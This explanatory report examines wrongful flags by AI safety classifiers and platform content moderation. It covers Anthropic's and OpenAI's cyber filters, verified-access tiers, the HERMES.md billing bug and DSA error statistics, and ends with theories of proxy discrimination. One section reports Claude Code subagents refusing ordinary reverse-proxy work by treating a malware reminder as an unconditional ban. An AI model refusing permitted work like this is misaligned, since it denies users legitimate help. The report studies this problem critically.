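Fable 5.1 still hands penetration testing, exploit writing and vulnerability scanning of compiled programs to Opus models. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Opus has security filters of its own, and in July Anthropic listed two categories that they blocked. The first was activities that are almost always malicious, such as developing ransomware. The second, "high-risk dual use", covered activities with legitimate defensive purposes, such as exploiting vulnerabilities to test them, so a penetration tester could get no answer from either model.

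Anthropic has published one comparison that suggests how much the filters lower a model's performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 60.9 percent. The filters probably account for much of this roughly 5-point gap, although chance variation between runs may have contributed. The gap can't be treated as a false positive rate, because some of the tasks may involve security work that Anthropic means to block.

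The filters also intervened in tests that have little to do with security. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a score of zero on every task where a safeguard intervened. It did the same for Fable 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. The company says the interventions probably lowered the results, but it doesn't say how many tasks they affected.

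A badly worded instruction can have a similar effect without any classifier. In April 2026, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that the program added a reminder whenever the model read a file. Arthur quotes the reminder in full in *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision*. It instructed the model to consider whether the file was malware, and then stated that the model "MUST refuse to improve or augment the code". The refusal presumably applied only to malware, but the wording didn't include that limit.

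The user was reorganizing a reverse proxy, an ordinary program that passes web traffic on to other servers. The main model usually understood the reminder as intended, but its subagents, helper models that each handled part of the job with less context, refused about half the time. In their explanations, the subagents treated reading any code as a reason to refuse. One reasoned that the code's legitimacy was irrelevant because the rule was unconditional. The report covers a single user's project, so the refusal rate may not hold elsewhere.

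### How OpenAI holds requests

OpenAI began restricting security work on its coding models before Fable's release. In February 2026, its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced that automated classifiers would look for suspicious activity on GPT-5.3-Codex. The company warned that the classifiers might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted them and its policies. It gave "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of an ambiguous request.

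By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI was putting some requests on hold in Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's help pages, the user sees a message that the request needs additional safety checks while a second automated check runs. If the answer passes, the model continues. If it doesn't, the user sees "This content can't be shown". Users who don't want to wait can retry with a faster but less capable model. Codex doesn't switch models silently, so the user knows which one is answering.

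A check can start because of what the current request or answer contains, or because the account has recently made many security or biology requests that OpenAI's systems flag as potentially risky. In the second case, the checks may apply for a while to everything the account sends to two of the GPT-5.6 models, even requests about unrelated subjects. More such activity extends the period.

The second trigger disadvantages specialists. A person whose job is defending networks will send many requests about attacks, so the volume that OpenAI treats as a warning sign may just reflect the job. Once the system has flagged enough of these requests, the person may also have to wait for answers to unrelated ones, such as a request for help with a spreadsheet. OpenAI says that a notice doesn't by itself mean it has found a violation. But giving feedback on a wrongly held answer doesn't lift the checks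 on the account.

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models face a harsher response. According to OpenAI's guidance page *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke their access to a model after enough suspicious activity. If a developer gives each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI may revoke only the flagged user's access, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the entire organization, including colleagues and customers who did nothing to trigger the filter. Developers who need access back before a seven-day period ends can contact support.

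OpenAI acknowledges in the guidance that its systems may "occasionally" flag legitimate security research and defensive work. It expects them to affect only "a small portion of traffic", but that estimate, like Anthropic's 95 percent, combines security professionals with everyone else. Neither the guidance nor the help pages give a false positive rate, so there is no sound basis for saying whether Codex or Claude flags legitimate security work more often.

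### Verified access

Both companies let security professionals verify their identity. This addresses the source of the ambiguity, because the text of a request can't show whether someone has permission to attack a system. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | Two days |
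| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations only, up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations only, up to 25 users | None |

Individual applicants must have a government photo ID ready and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. For Defense Access, an organization must confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. Anthropic will tighten both requirements on December 15. These rules protect against a different danger, an attacker taking over an approved account.

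The requirements for Red Team Access go much further. The organization must confirm that it runs background checks and controls its testers' devices. An in-house team must name its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide evidence of competence, such as professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. A security firm can qualify with a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm with neither needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review each organization together.

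Some honest people can't meet these conditions. An independent researcher can get Defense Access but can't apply for the tier that permits penetration testing. A new firm without accreditation or a public credit has to wait until it is a year old. Users of Claude's free plan can't join at all. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs separate approval for that work, and Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers write their own prompts to the model. Discrimination law is unlikely to help these people, since it generally doesn't protect an occupation.

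Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, unless their organization already has an exemption. This could be a serious drawback for testers whose prompts describe unfixed weaknesses. The company warns that approved members may still see refusals and blocks on work their tier allows. It can withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. People it turns down can reapply after seven days.

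OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program for security work has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Approval for Daybreak Blue covers a particular person or service, workspace, model and product, so someone with access in one place may not have it in another. Daybreak Red, which gives access to specialist models, needs separate approval. Managed workspaces can use the program only for approved internal work and can't extend it to customers.

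Access for biologists developed more slowly. In September 2026, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in its life sciences program, again in partnership with the US government, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organizations. The company now says the program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology filters. Anthropic also told applicants for its rare disease grants that projects likely to trigger the biology filter might be eligible for exemptions. OpenAI limits its biology program to eligible researchers at approved organizations, which excludes amateurs and people between jobs.

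Verified access uses a better proxy for intent than the original filter does, because someone with a security certificate and an established employer is much less likely to be an attacker than the average person who asks for an exploit. But a lack of credentials is weak evidence of bad intentions, and the original filter still applies to people without them, who are disproportionately beginners, freelancers and those outside the countries where the companies have opened their programs.

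### HERMES.md

The simplest example of a tool acting as a proxy concerned billing, not preventing harm. In April 2026, Anthropic was trying to keep some outside agent programs, including OpenClaw and a similar program called Hermes, from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions. Agents can use far more computing power than a person typing questions, so Anthropic wanted their users to pay by usage.

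A Claude Code user named sasha-id noticed a $200.98 charge for extra usage, although the user's subscription still had 86 percent of its weekly allowance left. Sasha-id tested the project's commit messages, the short notes that programmers write to describe each change, by repeatedly dividing them into groups until only the phrase that caused the charge, "HERMES.md", remained. If a recent commit message contained that file name, Claude Code billed the request as extra usage. Sasha-id reported the problem on April 25 as issue 53262 on Claude Code's GitHub page, with steps for reproducing it.

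Arthur reports that the trigger was the exact name "HERMES.md" in a recent commit message. The lowercase name had no effect, and neither did "HERMES.txt" or "AGENTS.md". A file named HERMES.md had no effect unless a recent commit message mentioned it. Like an auditor's word swap, sasha-id's test gives unusually clear evidence that the name alone changed the outcome.

The name reached Anthropic's check because Claude Code includes information about a project's recent changes in the text it sends to the model. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, called the problem "a bug with the 3rd party harness detection". A harness is the program that runs a model as an agent. The check looked for signs of an outside program and treated a mention of a file as use of that program, so a programmer could trigger it with a note that a colleague had written.

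Other users reported something similar with "OpenClaw" a few days later. One said that a commit message containing the word in a line of structured data ended the session at once, and another reported a charge of 20 cents for a one-word prompt. Several people couldn't reproduce the problem, so the evidence is weaker than for HERMES.md.

Anthropic's customer support at first told sasha-id that it was "unable to issue compensation" for technical errors that led to incorrect billing. The case then drew hundreds of comments on the forum Hacker News. Thariq, posting there as trq_, promised everyone affected a full refund and extra credit worth a month's subscription. He said the support process wasn't set up to pass such a complicated bug to engineers. The refund corrected the mistake for people Anthropic could identify, but getting it took a technically skilled customer and a lot of publicity.

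The incident shows why the consequence of a match matters, although it isn't a safety filter failure because Anthropic was enforcing its terms of use. Arthur accepts that Anthropic may need to detect outside programs to keep flat-rate plans affordable, but argues that it should keep detection separate from billing, confirm a match before charging anyone and keep a record that customers can check. A mistaken match would then lead to some extra analysis for the company instead of a charge for the customer.

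In May, Anthropic allowed outside agent programs on its paid plans again. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for using them. The company therefore still has to identify which program a request comes from, and if it gets this wrong, it can charge the wrong allowance.

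## Wrongful flags on live platforms

Sasha-id traced the HERMES.md fault by repeating the test until only the trigger was left. Someone whose post vanishes from Instagram can't easily do this, because each attempt risks another strike and nobody else can see the missing post. Most of what outsiders know about wrongful flags on live platforms therefore comes from the companies' own statistics and from appeals. A few internal studies that have become public give more detail about particular groups.

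### Meta's estimate of its own mistakes

In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), Meta estimated that precision averaged around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. This means that about 8 or 9 percent of what it removed had broken no rule.

Meta's first global figures on enforcement mistakes cover the third quarter of 2025. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or about 570,000 a day across the two platforms. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts mistakes at about 1 in 10 removals and less than 1 in 1,000 of all the content people produced. The second rate is much lower because it is a share of hundreds of billions of items, nearly all of which Meta left alone.

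Neither figure shows whom the mistakes affect. Precision could be 91 percent overall but only 60 percent for a group that accounts for one in nine removals, if it is 95 percent for the rest.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that in December 2024 the company was removing millions of items a day, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would rely more on user reports for less severe violations. It also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several reviews before a removal. By the end of March, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75 percent on a weekly basis.

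A platform can reduce wrongful removals just by removing less. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier. If the share of removals that were wrong had stayed the same, that drop would have cut wrongful removals under the policy by 54 percent. The share also seems to have fallen, but by less than the US figures might suggest. It was between 10 and 20 percent in December 2024 and 8 or 9 percent in mid-2026, though the two estimates may not cover the same kinds of content.

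Meta also changed some of its rules in January 2025, which makes it harder to tell how much more harmful content the reduction left up. The digital rights group SMEX argues that the changes affected how Meta assesses and reports violations such as hate speech, so Meta's figures probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms. If a rule no longer forbids an insult, leaving the insult up doesn't count as a miss. Meta says prevalence, its estimate of how much violating content people see, stayed largely the same. On Facebook, however, it rose slightly for bullying and from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent for violent and graphic content.

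Averages can hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025, but doesn't say what the bug was or whose posts it affected.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first reports in this format, which cover eight platforms in the second half of 2025. The first three columns of the table show what the platforms reported about their automated moderation.

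| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | True positive rate | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | none possible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
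| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

The last column is a calculation from the other three. If they all describe the same set of decisions, then

1 − accuracy = base rate × [(1 − true positive rate) + true positive rate × (1 − precision) / precision]

The first term in the brackets stands for missed violations and the second for wrongful flags. Solving for the base rate gives the share of violating items in the material each company checked.

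The results suggest that the companies measured very different things. Facebook's figures fit a sample of ordinary posts, in which violations are rare. TikTok's fit a sample in which 96 percent of the items broke the rules, so flagging everything would give a precision of 96 percent. TikTok probably checked mainly content that its systems had already flagged. The trade publication Global Dating Insights describes the 97.6 percent as the share of automated decisions that later checks confirmed. If so, TikTok's precision may be sound, but its true positive rate would leave out violations that its systems never flagged.

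Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of decisions, since a filter with that precision and true positive rate would be at least 88 percent accurate. Averaging across countries could produce this mismatch. YouTube's figures imply that its filters catch 15 of every 10,000 violations in users' posts, while it reported catching nearly all violations in ads. YouTube may have defined the measure for posts unusually. Ranking platforms by precision would therefore mean little.

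Even a small error rate affects many people at this scale. Drecksler (2026) reports in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review. If the precision of its automated moderation was still 97.6 percent, about 2.3 million of those automated removals were wrong. TikTok had 41 percent fewer human moderators for the EU than in October 2024.

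Facebook and Instagram broke down their figures for all 24 official EU languages, and X did so for 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Country is a poor substitute for language, because a Turkish speaker in Berlin counts toward Germany. Even a report covering every official EU language would leave out Turkish, Arabic and Romani, which many members of Europe's ethnic minorities speak, and would merge all dialects of each language.

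### Reversals by language

In its reports for the first half of 2025, the last before the common template, Meta gave an "automation overturn rate" for each language, which is the share of automated removals that the company later reversed. The table shows the rates for some languages, from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) and its companion report on Facebook (2025), along with the number of people reviewing content in each language across both platforms.

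| Language | Instagram | Facebook | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 22.1% | 16.2% | 23 |
| Dutch | 21.3% | 20.3% | 111 |
| Estonian | 16.8% | 6.4% | 3 |
| Slovak | 16.3% | 9.8% | 69 |
| Maltese | 9.1% | 24.7% | 1 |
| English | 6.7% | 10.7% | 310 |
| Italian | 6.6% | 23.1% | 343 |
| Spanish | 6.1% | 20.6% | 3,045 |

Italian and Spanish have among the lowest rates on Instagram and among the highest on Facebook, and Estonian follows the opposite pattern. So the Instagram rates alone might suggest that Meta's filters work worse in small languages, but the Facebook rates don't. If the filters simply misunderstood Italian, its rate should be high on both, unless the two platforms use quite different systems. The number of reviewers doesn't explain the differences either, since Spanish has far more reviewers than any other language.

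Meta also gives an overall rate of 4.1 percent for both platforms combined, lower than the rate for any single language on either platform. The overall figure seems to include other kinds of automated action, while the language tables cover only ordinary posts. The 4.1 percent therefore understates how often Meta reverses a decision about a post.

An overturn rate depends partly on how often people appeal. Suppose 10 percent of a filter's removals are wrong in each of two languages. If 80 percent of wrongly flagged users in the first language win a reversal, the overturn rate for that language is 8 percent. If speakers of the second language appeal half as often and succeed at the same rate, theirs is 4 percent, although the filter is just as inaccurate. Meta calls the measure "directionally approximate" because some reversals don't correct errors and some errors are never reversed.

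### Appeals and outside review

Platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). On Instagram, the reversal rate in the first half of 2025 varied by policy.

| Reason for removal on Instagram | Removals in the EU | Appeals | Restored | Restored, as a share of appeals |
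|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity | 1,702,347 | 364,143 | 215,448 | 59% |
| Dangerous organizations | 395,163 | 54,840 | 28,663 | 52% |
| Bullying | 851,416 | 140,573 | 28,834 | 21% |
| Hateful conduct | 1,443,511 | 217,371 | 34,975 | 16% |
| All reasons | 14,311,501 | 1,494,708 | 559,393 | 37% |

The shares are approximate because some restored posts relate to appeals from an earlier period.

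The low figure for hateful conduct might mean that Meta's filters for it are comparatively accurate, or that reviewers make the same mistakes as the filters. A reviewer who misreads a dialect, for example, would confirm the filter's mistake. A low reversal rate is therefore weak evidence that a filter treats a dialect fairly.

Under Facebook's cybersecurity policy, Meta received 41,393 appeals and restored 38,730 posts, a ratio of 94 percent. A ratio that high looks more like the result of a faulty rule or filter than a series of close calls. The published table doesn't describe the posts, so it doesn't show whether they came from people doing legitimate security work.

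Most removals never reach an appeal. The posts Instagram restored amount to about 4 percent of its removals, or 6.6 percent excluding spam. Meta estimated that up to 13 percent of Instagram removals worldwide were wrongful in the third quarter of 2025. The figures cover different periods and regions, but the gap suggests that many wrongly removed posts stay down.

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. One such body is Appeals Centre Europe. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, it disagreed with the platform in 52 percent of the nearly 600 removals it could examine. Because its reviewers weren't defending their own company's decision, their verdicts are better evidence of error than an internal reversal.

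Those verdicts still come from a tiny and unusual sample. They include 167 removals by Instagram, which removed 14.3 million posts in the EU in six months. People with a strong case are probably more likely to persist through both an internal and an outside appeal, so the verdicts don't show that half of all removals are wrong. The body overturned 35 of 77 hate speech removals. It didn't publish which groups the users belonged to, and 77 cases would be too few to compare, for example, Roma users with Muslim users.

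Platforms also often fail to give the body the content at issue. Of its roughly 10,300 decisions, 72 percent were default decisions in the user's favor because it never received the material. Counting these as overturned would give an error rate of 88 percent, which would mostly measure the platforms' failure to cooperate. The problem is worst for suspended accounts. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases from Facebook and Instagram.

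Appeals Centre Europe also disagreed with platforms in 70 percent of the 1,433 cases where they had left up posts reported as hate speech. In disputes from digiQ, a Slovak group that reports abuse of Roma, LGBTQI+ people, migrants and religious minorities, the figure was 84 percent. DigiQ chose which posts to dispute, so its figure doesn't measure how often platforms miss hate speech overall. But Slovak posts also had a fairly high overturn rate on Instagram, and a filter that handles a language poorly could both miss hate speech and flag innocent posts, as the commercial services did with text about LGBTQIA+ people.

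### Arabic, Hebrew and the word "shaheed"

The best-known findings about particular languages on Meta's platforms come from a 2022 review by the consultancy BSR. Meta commissioned the review, which covered its moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR examined company data and interviewed staff and affected people. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and that Meta's systems proactively detected potentially violating Arabic posts at a much higher rate. It also found that Meta more often left violating posts up when they were in Hebrew.

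BSR found no intentional bias, but it did identify causes. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it may have sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. A contractor also added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a block list after consulting a US government list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, so the block made posts about the mosque less visible.

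BSR had access to internal data, so its comparison is more convincing than one based on appeals. But its public report gave only the direction of the difference, not the error rates needed to judge its size. Meta has since built a Hebrew classifier, so the findings may not describe its current systems.

A second case involved the Arabic word "shaheed". It is often translated as "martyr", but Arabic speakers also use it for people who die in accidents or as victims of violence, and it is a common name. Meta removed every post that applied the word to someone it had designated as dangerous, because it treated this use as praise. In March 2024 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions and advises on its rules, recommended ending this blanket ban. The Board noted that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms.

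The Board advised Meta to remove such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, a call to use one or a reference to a designated attack. Meta accepted the core of this advice in July 2024. A news report that used the word for a dead militant could then stay up if it contained none of these signs and broke no other rule.

Measuring precision would not have revealed this problem. A reviewer who followed Meta's old rule would have marked the removal of a neutral news report as correct, since the rule forbade the report. An audit against a platform's own policy detects only the filter's errors in applying that policy, so it misses a policy that is too broad. Appeals Centre Europe has the same limitation, because it mainly checks whether a platform followed its own rules.

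Removals under Meta's policy on dangerous organizations still had a high reversal rate on Instagram in 2025, after the change. The published figures don't show how many of the restored posts were in Arabic or contained the word.

### Internal studies at Instagram and Twitter

Employees can compare groups in ways that outsiders can't. In 2019, according to NBC News' *Facebook ignored racial bias research, employees say*, researchers at Instagram tested proposed rules for the system that automatically removed accounts for bullying and other infractions. Under those rules, US users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50 percent more likely to lose their accounts than those whose activity suggested they were white.

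NBC's sources were two current employees and one former employee, all anonymous. The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors* adds that managers told the researchers to stop studying racial bias in the system. Instagram then introduced a slightly different version of the rules, according to Business Insider's *Black Instagram users were 50% more likely than white users* (2020), so the 50 percent figure may not describe what users experienced.

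The figure also compares removal rates, not error rates, and the researchers inferred race from activity, so they may have misclassified some people. A disparity of that size was a good reason to examine a sample of the disabled accounts, but it didn't establish how many removals were wrongful.

In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Twitter researchers Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2023) audited the company's English "marginal abuse" model for wrongful flags. Twitter used this model to decide which borderline posts to stop amplifying, so a flagged post stayed up but lost reach, and its author might never have noticed.

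The team used keywords, rather than guesses about users' race or dialect, to find kinds of speech that the model penalized too heavily. These included reclaimed slurs, identity terms and counterspeech, in which people answer abuse. Someone who quotes a racist insult to condemn it uses many of the same words as the person who wrote it.

This audit shows that a model used by a large platform had the same weaknesses as the classifiers in laboratory studies. It doesn't show how many Black or gay users lost reach, because anyone can use these words. The team also tried adding more harmless examples to the training data, much as Dixon and colleagues had done, and reported better fairness without a large loss in performance. Twitter has since become X, and the findings are evidence only about the earlier system.

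More recently, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that some of Meta's moderation mistakes had reportedly "heavily" censored LGBTQ+ content (EFF, 2025). This is a reason to investigate, but the post doesn't give the rate of such mistakes.

### Why outsiders can seldom measure a disparity

Comparing false positive rates requires sorting harmless posts by group, but platforms generally don't record users' race or dialect. An outsider can guess them from names, networks or word choice, but each method misclassifies some people, as did the tool that sorted web pages by dialect.

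The EU has a public database of moderation decisions, from which Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million entries from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Each entry gives details such as the ground for the decision and whether the platform used automation, but not the post or its author. An auditor therefore can't tell from an entry whether the post was harmless or in a particular dialect.

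Simple counts from the database aren't always reliable either. YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions against users' posts on its own initiative and under its own rules, but the database contains only 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries, yet labeled none of their database entries fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible because X made almost all of these decisions on the day users posted the content.

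Outsiders can collect public posts in advance and check later which ones have disappeared. Mosleh and colleagues did something similar with Twitter accounts. Saving the posts lets people judge whether they were harmful. But a post may disappear because its author deleted it, and the platform may block some posts before anyone can save them. Demoted posts still look normal to a researcher.

This approach also requires access to a lot of public data. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary views that both companies failed to give researchers adequate access and that Meta's mechanisms for challenging moderation decisions break the law. Statistics on appeals are less useful if users find it hard to appeal.

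The companies could measure disparities much better, but their usual monitoring can miss them. Meta says it first runs a new automated system without letting it act, while human reviewers check its decisions. After launch, the company tracks how many appeals users file and win, and engineers may investigate abnormal numbers. A fault that affects a small group barely changes those totals, and may not change them at all if the group's members rarely appeal.

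Meta also audits random samples of decisions by its algorithms and reviewers. It could estimate precision for particular languages and dialects by sampling each one separately and having people who know it well judge the posts. If the samples also included harmless posts that Meta left up, it could estimate false positive rates too. Neither estimate would require recording anyone's race, but only Meta has the removed posts.

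## When a neutral feature counts as a proxy for a protected group

A platform could sample its decisions by dialect to measure how often it wrongly flags African American English (AAE). To determine whether it was penalizing people for their race, it would also need a theory of what makes a neutral feature a proxy for a protected trait. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several, and these theories can lead to different conclusions about the same filter.

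In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the legal scholar Hellman (2025) compares these theories using three letters. P is the feature that may be a proxy, S is the protected trait, and T is the target, which for a safety filter is harmful content. US law requires a strong justification from anyone who treats people differently because of S. It requires much less from someone who relies on a neutral feature, and only if the practice has a disparate impact. Calling P a proxy for S means claiming that a decision based on P should have to meet the stricter requirement.

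The loosest definition comes from computing, where *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) defines proxies as features that correlate with protected attributes. But Gamal (2026) points out in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* that nearly every input to an algorithm correlates with race in some way, so a developer who removed all such inputs would have few left.

### Features that predict through a protected trait

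In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) ask why a neutral feature is useful. In one version of their example, the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information. The insurer's algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease, because members make more claims.

Suppose that 40 percent of people with the gene make a claim, compared with 10 percent of everyone else, and that 80 percent of the group's members have the gene. About 34 percent of members will then make a claim. But people with the gene make claims at the same rate whether or not they have joined the group, so membership doesn't help predict claims once the insurer knows who has the gene. If P (membership) stops predicting T (claims) when statisticians control for S (the gene), then P was useful only because it revealed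 S.

In Prince and Schwarcz's version of the example, the Facebook group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are linked to certain cancers. An insurer that charged members more would probably hurt Black applicants disproportionately. But Prince and Schwarcz consider membership a proxy for genetic risk and not for race, because it would predict claims equally well among applicants of the same race.

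Hellman's counterexample is a bank whose algorithm isn't given borrowers' race but uses their zip codes to predict whether they will repay a loan. The bank turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers. Zip codes also reflect wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment among borrowers of the same race. The test therefore doesn't count zip codes as a proxy for race, though many people consider them a textbook example.

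This objection works best against a strict reading of Prince and Schwarcz. Hellman takes them to mean that a proxy must predict the target only through its association with a protected group, but they wrote that its usefulness must derive "at least in part" from its disparate impact. On that wording, a zip code could count as a proxy if some of its predictive power came from race and the bank had no more direct data, such as income, to replace it. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), the US Federal Reserve does use the strict definition.

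### Features with a history of discrimination

As Hellman describes the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson's account, a neutral feature is a proxy for a protected trait when a decision-maker's use of the feature picks out certain people because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against people with that trait. The feature and the trait don't have to correlate today.

This account fits the bank example well, since past discrimination plausibly explains why zip codes are linked to race. It fits the Facebook group less well. People with a genetic disease would probably seek each other out even in a society that had never discriminated against them, so by this account membership wouldn't count as a proxy for genetic risk.

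Hellman also questions Johnson's method. Johnson treats the feeling that a case is "morally dubious" as a sign that the feature has a meaningful connection to the protected group. But that feeling may only show that people think the law should treat the feature like membership in the group, and may not reveal a fact about the feature itself.

### Features chosen on purpose

Under US constitutional law, the test is what the decision-maker intended. Massachusetts once gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs, at a time when 97.7 percent of veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the preference would be intentional sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" that effect. Under this test, veteran status would be a proxy for sex only if lawmakers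 chose it for its link with sex.

By this rule, neither the insurer nor the bank uses a proxy. Machine learning would rarely involve one, because a training algorithm has no intentions and its developers seldom tell it to find stand-ins for race. The courts haven't settled whether intention is enough by itself. If a university favors applicants whose parents didn't go to college in order to admit more Black and Latino students, it has chosen parental education for its link with race, and legal scholars disagree about whether the law allows this.

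### Putting a number on a proxy

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) look for proxies inside a program by examining the result of each step in its calculation. The program uses a proxy if a step's result is strongly associated with membership in the protected group and also affects the final output.

A bank could use neighborhood as a proxy for race without this showing in its rejection rates. For example, it might reject applicants from Black neighborhoods who are keen to borrow and applicants from white neighborhoods who aren't. If half the applicants in each kind of neighborhood are keen, the bank rejects both groups equally often, so the rates don't reveal the discrimination. But one step in the calculation still sorts people by neighborhood, and the decision depends on that step.

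The team measures association on a scale from 0, where P and S are unrelated, to 1, where each perfectly predicts the other:

association = 1 − [H(P | S) + H(S | P)] / H(P, S)

H is uncertainty in bits. H(P | S) is the uncertainty that remains about P for someone who knows S, and H(P, S) is the uncertainty about both together. The team measures influence by replacing a step's result with the result for a randomly chosen person and calculating how often the output changes. An auditor sets a minimum for each measure. A human then judges whether the use is acceptable, for instance because a business needs it.

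A dialect can score low on this scale even if it is strong evidence of a speaker's race. Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 users are Black, and 50 of the Black users and 10 of the others write in AAE. A user who writes in AAE is then 83 percent likely to be Black, compared with 10 percent for users in general. But the association is only 0.23, mainly because half of the Black users don't write in AAE. The dialect would count as a proxy if an auditor set the minimum at 0.2, but not at 0.5.

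Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, argues that an average of this kind can miss a feature that only part of a group has. Sharma's test instead finds the value of P that reveals the most about S, which in this example is writing in AAE. P counts as a proxy if members of the group make up a large enough share of the people with that value:

minimum share = B × g / (1 − g + B × g)

Here g is the group's share of all users. B, which again somebody has to choose, is how many times as likely as everyone else the group's members must be to have the feature. Under this formula, the evidence must be equally strong for small and large groups. If B is 19, the minimum share for a group that makes up 10 percent of users is 68 percent, so AAE would count as a proxy for race.

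Sharma's test shows what a feature could reveal, but not whether a model uses it. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), which examines direct discrimination in EU law, uses a separate test for each question.

### The mutual information test

In 2026, Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, proposed a legal test that ignores individual features and looks only at a system's decisions. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

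I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

X is the protected trait and Y is the decision. The formula compares how often each combination of trait and decision occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated. Swisher's example is a hiring model that recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. An applicant's race is fairly easy to guess from the model's decision, and the mutual information is 0.278 bits out of a possible 1. If lawmakers set a ceiling of 0.1 bits, the law would presume that the model discriminates by proxy. Swisher also suggests dividing by the uncertainty about the trait itself, so that one ceiling, perhaps 10 percent, could apply to groups of different sizes.

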